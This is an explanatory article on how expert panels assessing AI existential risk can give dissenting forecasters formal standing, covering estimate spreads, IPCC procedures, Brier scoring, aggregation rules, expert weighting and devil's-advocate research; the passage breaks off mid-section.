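# Giving Dissenting Forecasters Formal Standing in AI Risk Assessment

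## What does it mean to give a dissenting forecaster formal standing?

International expert panels, government institutes, AI companies and research groups publish assessments of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI). A dissenter is a contributor who rejects an assessment's main estimate or finding. Dissenters have formal standing when the organisation's written procedure gives them a right to have their view heard, recorded or answered, or to trigger or block an action. A hearing that the chair was free to refuse does not give a dissenter formal standing.

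A dissenting forecaster may think the risk is higher or lower than the panel does. If a panel settles on a 5% chance of catastrophe, a member who believes 0.1% and a member who believes 50% are both dissenters. Sceptical forecasters, who put the risk low, and concerned forecasters, who put it high, can each be in the minority, depending on who sits on the panel.

### How far apart the estimates are

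In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. Well-known individuals differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers the probability effectively zero. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group finished at a median of 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's median of 0.12%.

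Part of this spread comes from people answering different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three estimates from researchers with experience at leading laboratories. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts extinction above 10% within a decade, Geoffrey Irving puts it at about 50% with no stated time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Nobody can rank these estimates without first agreeing on a time limit and a condition. The condition alone can make a large difference. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Wording matters too. *Artificial General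 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that two ways of describing human-level AI produced median arrival dates more than 69 years apart.

The disagreement that remains once the wording is fixed seems to be mostly about how the world works. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments that guests made on a long-running interview podcast. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about causes and effects. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to settle the matter with evidence, because evidence can test a forecast in a way it cannot test a value.

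A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann suggests that such disagreement should not last. Rational people who start from identical prior probabilities must hold the same estimate if each one's current estimate is common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* identifies the assumption of identical priors as the weak point. Forecasters of AI risk plainly do not have identical priors. In a 2022 tournament summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average and generalist forecasters put it at 0.38%. Extensive debate brought little convergence.

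Some people distrust numerical estimates of catastrophic AI risk altogether. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) mockingly asks why anyone faced with so tangled a question should not "just make up a number". But an assessing body that leaves out the number will still face disagreement. Readers will infer a level of risk from phrases such as "unlikely" or "a serious possibility", and members who would have disputed the number will dispute the wording.

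### Disagreement in the field and dissent within a body

A dissenter, in the sense used here, rejects a position that a body has adopted. The researchers in the 2023 survey disagreed with one another, but the survey had no agreed finding for them to reject. An outsider may learn very little about the field from the amount of dissent inside such a body, since it depends on whom the body recruited. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a close variant of the survey question to the audience of an event at Harvard University. The median answer fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. A panel drawn from that audience would have had sceptical dissenters, whereas the dissenters on a panel drawn from the survey would have been the more concerned forecasters. Language models could also hide the field's disagreement if assessors came to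 rely on them for estimates. Kauk put the same question to 241 models, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk warns that this may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

Sometimes there is no majority to dissent from. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three areas of AI risk most concerned them through 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of their lists. When opinions are this scattered, it is better for an assessment body to publish the distribution than to choose one view and label everyone else a minority.

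The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has separate rules for disagreement in the field and dissent among its own members. Its report authors must identify conflicting views that have significant scientific or technical support and set out the arguments for them. If members cannot reach consensus on a report, differing views "shall be explained and, upon request, recorded" (quoted in Skea, 2025, *Aspiring to consensus*). An organisation could follow the first rule without giving its own dissenting members any rights.

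### Degrees of standing

Rights for dissenters differ in how much they oblige the organisation to do. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Standing | What the dissenter can demand | What the organisation may still do |
|---|---|---|
| To be consulted | A chance to comment before the finding is final | Ignore the comment and give no reason |
| To be recorded | Publication of the disagreement with the finding | Leave the disagreement unanswered |
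| To receive a written answer | A reply that addresses the objection | Keep the finding as it was |
| To trigger an inquiry | A fresh examination of the disputed point | Reach the same finding again |
| To block a finding | No publication of the finding without the dissenter's consent | Drop or reword the disputed passage |

The IPCC is a useful example because its procedures include nearly every degree of standing and give them to different people. Outside experts can comment on drafts, normally for eight weeks. After the panel accepts a report, the IPCC (2013) rules require it to publish the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses on its website, so anyone can check how the authors dealt with an objection. The panel also has a protocol for handling possible errors in published reports, which is the closest thing in its rules to an inquiry.

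The strongest powers belong to governments, which are the panel's members. They go through each summary for policymakers line by line and must use their best endeavours to reach consensus. A government that cannot agree has no formal veto and is entitled only to an explanation and a record of its view. In footnotes to a 2007 summary, Austria refused to agree to a sentence on nuclear power, and Tuvalu questioned a description of forest projects as low-cost. In practice, though, the search for consensus can stop work altogether. Skea, who chairs the panel, reported in May 2025 that after three plenary sessions its members still had not agreed a schedule for the main volumes of their next assessment.

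The rights to trigger an inquiry or block a finding create a statistical problem that the weaker rights do not. When any one member of a group can act alone, the decision depends on whoever most overestimates the case for acting. This is the unilateralist's curse described in the paper mentioned above. If each of twenty panel members has an independent 5% chance of mistakenly objecting to a sound finding, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Because a mistaken inquiry takes up time but a mistaken veto blocks a sound finding, an organisation has good reason to grant the right to trigger an inquiry more freely than the right to veto, or to require several members to act together.

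### Four forms of organised dissent

Four arrangements recur in the literature, and each can carry more than one of the degrees above.

An adversarial collaboration is a joint study by opponents who agree beforehand on the method and on what would count against each side. In work on AI risk, participants have also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a forecaster's estimate or narrow the gap between the two sides.

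A minority report is a published statement by members of a group who reject some or all of its findings. It can range from a footnote, like Austria's, to a rival report.

A devil's advocate is someone a group assigns to argue against its view, whatever that person believes. The right to speak comes with the role, unlike in authentic dissent, where the speaker holds the opposing view.

In a structured disagreement exercise, a whole group goes through fixed stages in which people state, exchange and revise their estimates. According to Hadshar, 169 forecasters went through four such stages in the 2022 tournament mentioned above.

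### How to score a forecaster

To find out whether any of these arrangements improves estimates, an assessor needs a way to measure their quality. A single probability forecast is hard to judge, because a forecaster who gave rain a 30% chance was not wrong if it rained. Over many forecasts, however, an assessor can see two qualities.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* gives the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 0.8 on many occasions and sees the event occur four times in five. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

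The Brier score captures both. Glenn Brier introduced it in 1950 to check weather forecasts, according to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, and the US intelligence community later used it to pick the winners of [its forecasting tournaments of 2011 to 2015](#). The score is the average of (*f* − *o*)² over all the questions, where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers also add the squared error for the event not happening, which doubles every score. *Compromising improves forecasting* uses this version, in which the same forecaster scores 0.5.

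Here are two invented forecasters on ten questions, four of which turned out "yes".

| Questions | Outcome | A's forecast | A's squared error (each) | B's forecast | B's squared error (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Happened | 40% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 4 | Did not happen | 40% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.81 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Did not happen | 40% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 10 | Happened | 40% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.81 |
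| **Brier score** | | | **0.24** | | **0.17** |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the events happened, but has no discrimination. Forecaster B is somewhat overconfident. Three in four of the events B put at 90% happened, as did one in six of those B put at 10%. B still has the better Brier score, and a standard decomposition, which *How to measure metacognition* attributes to Murphy, shows why. The score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for resolution, which measures discrimination. The variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for both forecasters. A has no penalty or credit, so A scores 0.24. B has a penalty of about 0.012 and a credit of about 0.082, so B scores about 0.17.

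If A's numbers were a panel's main estimates and B were the dissenter, checking only calibration would favour the panel. But ten questions are weak evidence either way. If two more of the events B put at 10% had happened, B would have scored 0.33 and A 0.28.

The Brier score also gives a dissenter no reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes the probability is *p* and reports *f* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is smallest when *f* equals *p*. A dissenter who believes 20% but reports 60% to raise the panel's forecast from 5% should expect a larger penalty than if they had reported 20%. But this incentive works only for questions that resolve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts have no track record to check when they forecast the arrival of human-level AI.

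### Accuracy and legitimacy

An organisation may want dissent to make its estimates more accurate or to gain legitimacy. A dissenter can improve an estimate by contributing new information or pointing out a mistake. A body or report has legitimacy when people accept it as fair and entitled to be heeded, whether or not it is accurate.

The best evidence that a form of dissent improves accuracy would be lower Brier scores on resolved questions in groups that used it than in similar groups that didn't. A dissenter who later proves right is weaker evidence, because somebody in a large enough minority will be right by luck. Changes of mind are weaker still. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participating scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% called the matter complicated, but a belief can shift and become less accurate.

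Assessing legitimacy requires evidence about whether readers who reject the main estimate still think the process was fair, and whether they cite the report or act on it. Responses from sceptical and concerned readers need to be counted separately, because a report can win over one group by offending the other.

A procedure can add legitimacy to an assessment without ensuring its accuracy, as the climate panel shows. According to *Governmental Approval*, governments that have approved a summary are generally not expected to dispute it later in other international negotiations. This adds considerably to the summary's legitimacy. Social scientists increasingly doubt that the approval process also keeps politics out of the text. The panel's procedures also failed to keep a plain error out of its 2007 assessment, which contained a poorly substantiated date for the disappearance of the Himalayan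 glaciers. The panel expressed regret in 2010 and blamed poor application of its own rules. Conversely, a critic who corrects an estimate in private makes it more accurate but gives outside readers no new reason to trust it.

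## When does a minority forecast make a group's estimate more accurate?

A dissenting forecast can make a group's estimate more accurate only if it changes that estimate. That depends on the aggregation rule, which turns the members' forecasts into one number. Suppose eleven people estimate the probability of a catastrophe from AI. Nine say 0.12% and two say 20%, the final medians of the sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration.

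The median, or middle forecast, is 0.12%. The mean is (9 × 0.12% + 2 × 20%) / 11, or about 3.7%. Another common rule is to average the log-odds. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, about −6.72 for 0.12% and −1.39 for 20%. The panel's average log-odds are −5.75, which is a probability of about 0.32%. The mean is about 30 times the median.

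The next table shows what happens if the dissenters become more extreme, or if the sceptics are in the minority.

| Panel | Median | Mean | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.12%, two at 20% | 0.12% | 3.7% | 0.32% |
| Nine at 0.12%, two at 50% | 0.12% | 9.2% | 0.41% |
| Nine at 20%, two at 0.12% | 20% | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Nine at 20%, two at 0.012% | 20% | 16.4% | 5.9% |

The two dissenters have no effect on the median, and even five dissenters out of eleven would not move it if the other six agreed. Dissenters who think the risk is high move the mean a lot, but sceptical dissenters hardly change it even when they cut their estimate tenfold. Averaging log-odds has the opposite bias, because it depends on ratios. Anyone who picks the rule after seeing the forecasts can therefore favour one side without changing any forecast.

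### The diversity prediction theorem

The squared error of a group's mean forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of the forecasts, which measures how much they disagree. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* (Hong, Lamberson and Page, 2021) applies this "diversity prediction theorem" to groups that combine people and algorithms.

Three forecasts of 10% and one of 60% have a mean of 22.5% and a variance of 0.0469. If the event happens, the forecasts' average squared error is 0.6475, and subtracting the variance leaves 0.6006, which is the squared error of the mean, (1 − 0.225)². If it does not happen, the average squared error is 0.0975, and subtracting the variance leaves 0.0506, which is 0.225².

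A dissenter usually raises the average error as well as the variance, so we can't tell from the theorem alone whether more disagreement makes the group more accurate. We have to compare the group's error with and without the dissenter. Without the 60% forecast, the mean would be 10%, with a squared error of 0.81 if the event happened and 0.01 if it did not. Including it lowers the squared error by about 0.209 if the event happens and raises it by about 0.041 if it does not. If the true probability is *p*, the dissenter improves the expected Brier score when 0.209*p* is greater than 0.041(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 16.25%.

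Including the 60% forecast raises the group's mean from 10% to 22.5%, which makes it more accurate if the true probability is above 16.25%, the midpoint between the two means. This is because the expected Brier score of a forecast *f* is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)², where *p* is the true probability, so the mean closer to *p* has the lower (better) expected score. A dissenter can therefore improve the group's estimate even when their own forecast is less accurate than the majority's. If the true probability is 20%, the 60% forecast is off by 40 percentage points and the others by 10, yet including it reduces the group's error from 10 points to 2.5.

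In the panel of eleven, including the two concerned forecasters makes the mean more accurate if the true probability is above about 1.9%, but the panel disagrees about whether it is that high.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises Page for arguing that large diversity implies a small error. A squared error cannot be negative, so the average individual error in a group must be at least as large as the diversity of its forecasts. In *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, Nobre and Fontanari (2020) asked people to guess how many candies a jar held, how long a strip of paper was and how many pages a book had. They found no significant correlation between the diversity of the estimates and the crowd's error. They describe this as a disagreement with the diversity prediction theorem, but the theorem is an algebraic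 identity, which no experiment can refute. Their result is evidence against the looser belief that more diverse crowds are more accurate.

### Shared information and correlated errors

Nobody knows the true probability in advance, but a group can ask whether its dissenters are likely to make the same mistakes as everyone else. Suppose that eleven forecasters are equally skilled, that their errors average out to zero in the long run, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5. Their mean is only about as accurate as the mean of 1.8 independent forecasters. Adding a twelfth forecaster like the others would reduce the mean's expected squared error by less than 1%, while adding an equally skilled one whose errors are independent of theirs would reduce it by about 15%. The independent forecaster would improve the mean even if their own expected squared error were twelve times that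 of a typical colleague.

This gives one answer to the question in *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) of whether a group should add a highly skilled member or a less skilled one whose predictions differ systematically from the rest. The paper also cites evidence that people's predictions become more correlated when they can see one another's, and that the crowd can become less accurate. A panel that wants useful dissent should therefore collect everyone's forecasts before discussion starts.

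Correlated errors tend to make a crowd overconfident, because one mistake repeated by ten people looks like ten confirmations. But when people hold separate pieces of evidence, their average tends to be underconfident. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An expert who has seen one flip land heads should give a probability of 2/3 that the next flip will too. If two experts saw the same flip, their average of 2/3 is correct. If they saw different flips and both landed heads, the correct probability is 3/4, but their average is still 2/3.

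### Extremising

Extremising corrects an underconfident average by pushing it further from its starting point, usually towards 0% or 100%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's team won the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament with a method that included this step. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) quotes Tetlock's example of moving 70% to 85% and 30% to 15%, which roughly squares the odds. In the coin example, raising the odds to the power 1.58 turns 2 to 1 into the correct 3 to 1.

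*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) attributes underconfidence in aggregated forecasts to two causes. Random errors near the ends of the probability scale can go further towards the middle than away from it, which pulls the mean towards 50% but does not affect the median. Forecasters also hedge because they know they lack some of the available evidence, and this affects the mean, the median and the average of log-odds.

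Ordinary extremising takes no account of who disagrees with whom. Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2024), in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, added a term for contrarian minorities. A small group far above the majority gives the distribution of forecasts a long upper tail, and a small group far below gives it a long lower one. Their formula is

log-odds of the final estimate = *a* + *b* × (log-odds of the mean) + *c* × (excess skewness)^(1/3),

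where excess skewness measures how much more lopsided the forecasts are than one would expect from their mean and variance. The values of *a*, *b* and *c* come from past questions with known outcomes. If *c* is positive, the final estimate moves towards the minority. If past minorities were usually wrong, *c* is negative and the estimate moves away from them.

Powell and colleagues tested the formula on 462 geopolitical questions from the tournament, each with about 500 forecasters, and on 500 general knowledge statements. They scored it only on questions they had not used to fit it. In both sets *c* was positive, so contrarian minorities had tended to have useful information. The adjusted estimate was on the correct side of 50% for 95% of the geopolitical questions, compared with 91% for ordinary extremising.

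*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) compared simpler rules for combining forecasts on 899 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, giving more weight to recent forecasts. Scores in the table can be compared only within each set of questions.

| Questions | Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus (Sevilla) | Mean | 0.122 |
| Metaculus (Sevilla) | Median | 0.121 |
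| Metaculus (Sevilla) | Average of log-odds | 0.116 |
| Metaculus (Sevilla) | Average of log-odds, extremised | 0.111 |
| Geopolitical (Powell and colleagues) | Mean | 0.098 |
| Geopolitical (Powell and colleagues) | Mean, extremised | 0.061 |
| Geopolitical (Powell and colleagues) | Mean, extremised and adjusted for skewness | 0.046 |

Sevilla chose the extremising power in that table after seeing the outcomes, which makes its score look better than it should. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) warns that such corrections are ad hoc and prone to overfitting. But a power derived from theory, which Sevilla took from work by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, did just as well on the Metaculus questions. The score improved further, to 0.106, when Sevilla extremised away from 36% instead of 50%, but 36% was the share of questions that had resolved "yes", which was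 also known only in hindsight.

The starting point matters far more for a rare catastrophe. Doubling the log-odds distance between the panel's log-odds average of 0.32% and a starting point of 50% gives about 0.001%. Using a starting point of 0.1% instead gives about 1%, roughly a thousand times higher. There are no past cases of human extinction to help choose between these starting points, so an assessment body has little basis for extremising. The skewness adjustment has a further problem, because eleven forecasts are too few to measure skewness reliably.

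### Weighting forecasters by performance

Another approach is to test the forecasters and give more weight to those who do well. The best-known version is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke published in 1991. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) explains how it works. Experts answer "seed" questions from their own field, whose answers the organiser knows but they do not. For each unknown quantity, they give a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should have a 5% chance of lying below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value.

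A statistical test then compares these percentages with where the true answers fell. The calibration score is the test's p-value, roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. A second score, for information, is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

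Two hypothetical experts each answer 20 seed questions. For the first, the four ranges contain 2, 8, 8 and 2 true answers, close to the ideal of 1, 9, 9 and 1. For the second, they contain 4, 6, 6 and 4. Their calibration scores are about 0.62 and 0.006, so if their information scores are equal, the first expert gets about 100 times as much weight as the second. A lone dissenter who scores well on the seed questions can therefore outweigh the rest of a panel, whatever the dissenter's view.

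Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, examined 49 studies with 530 experts. They set performance weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. They also reassigned answers at random among the experts on each panel, and found that the real differences between experts were too large to be luck.

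These results are less decisive than they look, because Cooke and colleagues judged the methods by the product of calibration and information, which the classical model also uses to set its weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to an earlier result, in which the classical model beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. In the newer test, the advantage of performance weights came from narrower ranges. Their average calibration score was 0.43, lower than the 0.54 for equal weights.

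An expert's calibration is also hard to measure with a short test. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Calleo points out that related seed questions make calibration even harder to measure, because one surprise can spoil many answers. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. Seed questions about AI would be especially vulnerable to this problem, since the general pace of progress affects nearly all of them. A good score on questions about next year's benchmarks may also be weak evidence of good judgment about extinction by 2100.

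*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (2014) weights people by how much they contribute to the group's performance, which is closer to the with-and-without comparison made above for the 60% forecaster. In a test with 1,233 judges and almost 200 current events, this weighting beat unweighted averages. The method gives more weight to dissenters who are right when the group is wrong, but it too needs questions that resolve.

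### The surprisingly popular method

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a method that can pick out an informed minority without using anyone's track record. Each person answers a question and also predicts how other people will answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than the group predicted.

Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes because they know the city is large and historic. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they also expect to be in the minority. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it were not. People who don't know whether it is the capital will predict that between 60% and 90% say yes. Only 60% actually do, so "no", the correct answer, is more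 popular than predicted. Weighting the votes by confidence would not have helped, since both sides were about equally sure.

Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The art prices show how shared knowledge can mislead a crowd. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so they guess low when a work is unfamiliar. An average professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

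The results are weaker for future events. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered studies. These are the percentages of correct predictions.

| Events and forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games, all participants | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| The same games, top fifth on a knowledge quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
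| 110 US election races, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| The same races, top scorers on a knowledge quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games, knowledgeable participants | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The gains among knowledgeable people are consistent but amount to only a few events in each study. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight did better in all three studies. An earlier football study seemed more favourable until Lee, Danileiko and Vi's *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* corrected a coding error. The method picked 170 of 256 winners, not 174, which put it slightly below its benchmarks instead of slightly above them.

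The method is attractive for AI risk because nobody has to wait for the outcome. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) takes a similar approach to numerical estimates. It asks each judge to predict the average of the others' estimates so that an analyst can correct for information they share. But Prelec and colleagues warn that on controversial topics people may misreport their predictions to help their own side. A deeper problem is that the method relies on the majority not realising what it is missing. Sceptical and concerned forecasters have argued in public for years and can probably predict each other's answers well. If so, neither answer will be surprisingly popular, even if one side is right.

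### One number or the whole distribution

Any single number leaves out information that a reader may need. Powell and colleagues show three crowds with the same mean forecast of 30%. One has no contrarian minority, another has a minority far above the rest, and the third has a minority far below. If a report gave only the mean, the three would look identical. In the panel of eleven, no member's forecast is close to the mean of 3.7%.

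For quantities such as arrival dates or death tolls, asking each expert for a full probability distribution is better still. In one study described by Cooke and colleagues, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, whereas the median of their combined distributions was close to 200. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) found that adding experts, or making a panel more diverse, worsened averages of single-number forecasts but helped when experts gave distributions. Averaging single numbers is less of a concern when experts forecast the probability of one event, because no outlier can exceed 100%.

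Publishing the whole distribution leaves more work for decision-makers. Suppose a regulator would require an expensive safeguard if the probability of catastrophe were above 1%. The panel's mean would justify the safeguard, but its median and its log-odds average would not. A regulator who receives only the eleven forecasts has to choose a rule for combining them, probably with less expertise than the panel and perhaps with a preference for one of the answers. The panel can avoid this by choosing a rule before it collects any forecasts and publishing the resulting estimate alongside the distribution. Busy officials may then read only that estimate, and if the rule is the median, the two dissenters will have had no influence on it.

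## Does an appointed devil's advocate work as well as a real dissenter?

No aggregation rule can take account of a forecast that nobody on the panel has made. If everyone agrees, an organisation can recruit someone who holds the opposing view or appoint a devil's advocate to argue for it. The Catholic Church created the role in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. According to the psychologist Charlan Nemeth in *Spirituality & Health*'s "How to Make the Best Decisions" (2018), the Church abolished the traditional position in 1983 and later invited a real opponent, the writer Christopher Hitchens, to argue against Mother Teresa.

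The modern case for appointing a devil's advocate comes from the psychologist Irving Janis, who blamed groupthink for foreign-policy failures such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. *Looking for groupthink* quotes the 1972 definition of the term as a "deterioration of mental efficiency, reality testing, and moral judgment" that comes from pressure within the group. Members of a close-knit group keep their doubts to themselves, and everyone mistakes the silence for agreement. Janis recommended that leaders assign someone to challenge the preferred option. Objecting is then part of that person's job, so nobody has to risk their standing with colleagues to do it.

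Janis's theory of groupthink became popular before researchers had confirmed it. In *Beyond Fiasco*, Aldag and Fuller counted more than 700 citations of his work between January 1989 and June 1992, and noted that the theory had not changed since 1971 despite problems with it and the related research. But a devil's advocate might help a group even if Janis was wrong about why groups fail, and experimenters have tested the role directly.

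### Devil's advocates compared with consensus

In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for small groups to work on a business case. In the devil's advocacy groups, some members criticised the others' plan. In the dialectical inquiry groups, the critics also had to offer a rival plan based on opposing assumptions. The consensus groups talked until they agreed. Both methods with built-in criticism led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, but the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the decision and keep working together.

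*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) explains part of the advantage by comparing each group's work with that of its own members. Consensus groups did not do significantly better than their average member. This matters to anyone assembling a panel, because a group that only matches its average member has gained nothing from meeting. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better recommendations than even their best member.

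Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) studied fast-advancing middle managers involved in strategic planning in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*. Groups improved with practice, but those that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy were again less willing to accept their decisions than those that used consensus. An assessment body that appoints a critic may therefore produce a better report that its own members are less willing to defend.

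Researchers disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. The 1986 experiment found that dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, found the opposite in a study of 25 groups working on a complex planning task, although devil's advocacy took longer. Cosier and Aplin (1980) randomly assigned 32 planners from the charity United Way of America to four conditions. Judges rated the dialectical inquiry reports as generally worse than the others and thought the devil's advocacy reports took a more appropriate degree of risk. This is weak evidence because there were only about eight planners in each condition.

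Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the early experiments found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, calls the research mixed and heavily dependent on context, and notes that little of it took place in organisations outside the laboratory.

The business-case studies measured the quality of plans and assumptions, not the accuracy of probabilities, so they don't show whether a devil's advocate improves calibration. They also compared devil's advocacy with ordinary discussion. Since devil's advocacy gives a group a more structured meeting as well as a critic, the improvement might come from the structure.

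### Role-played and authentic dissent

In two experiments published in 2001, Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who held the opposing view. In the first, four people sat at a partitioned table and used computers to discuss compensation for an injured person. Every participant initially favoured less than $150,000. The messages they received were prewritten. In some groups all the other members seemed to agree with the participant, and in others one member argued for a high award. This member made the same arguments each time, but some participants believed the member was sincere and others believed the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

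Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their original position. The devil's advocate seems to have helped them convince themselves that they had been right.

The second experiment tested whether a devil's advocate works better when they believe the case they have to argue. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed scripted comments. The accomplice played either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Only sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative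 ones. The devil's advocate who was known to believe the argument did no better than the other two, even though the only difference from the sincere dissenter was that the experimenter had assigned the role.

Nemeth suggests that people treat a role-player differently because they cannot hope to change the mind of someone playing a part. The finding is striking, but it is about thoughts and ideas rather than accuracy. Judgments about compensation for pain and suffering can't be checked against a correct amount, and a longer list of solutions may not contain a better one. The script also prevented the devil's advocate from responding to objections, whereas a good critic in a real meeting would respond.

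Two experiments with three-person groups come closer to a working panel. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. Some groups agreed beforehand on the best option, and others were split two to one. Half of the conditions added a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how much each group sought information supporting the option it already preferred. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, partly because it affected people's confidence.

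In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that the tendency to keep putting money into a losing option fell over a series of decisions in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. So an organisation may not have to choose between the two. A formal role might give a group that already disagrees a reason to keep arguing instead of letting the majority end the discussion.

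### Can a dissenter help by being wrong?

A dissenter's forecast can improve a panel's average even if it is less accurate than the majority's, as the 60% forecast in the previous section did. Dissent may also improve a discussion, even when the dissenter is wrong, by bringing out facts the group would otherwise have missed. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment designed to separate this effect from the benefit of having someone in the group who knows the right answer.

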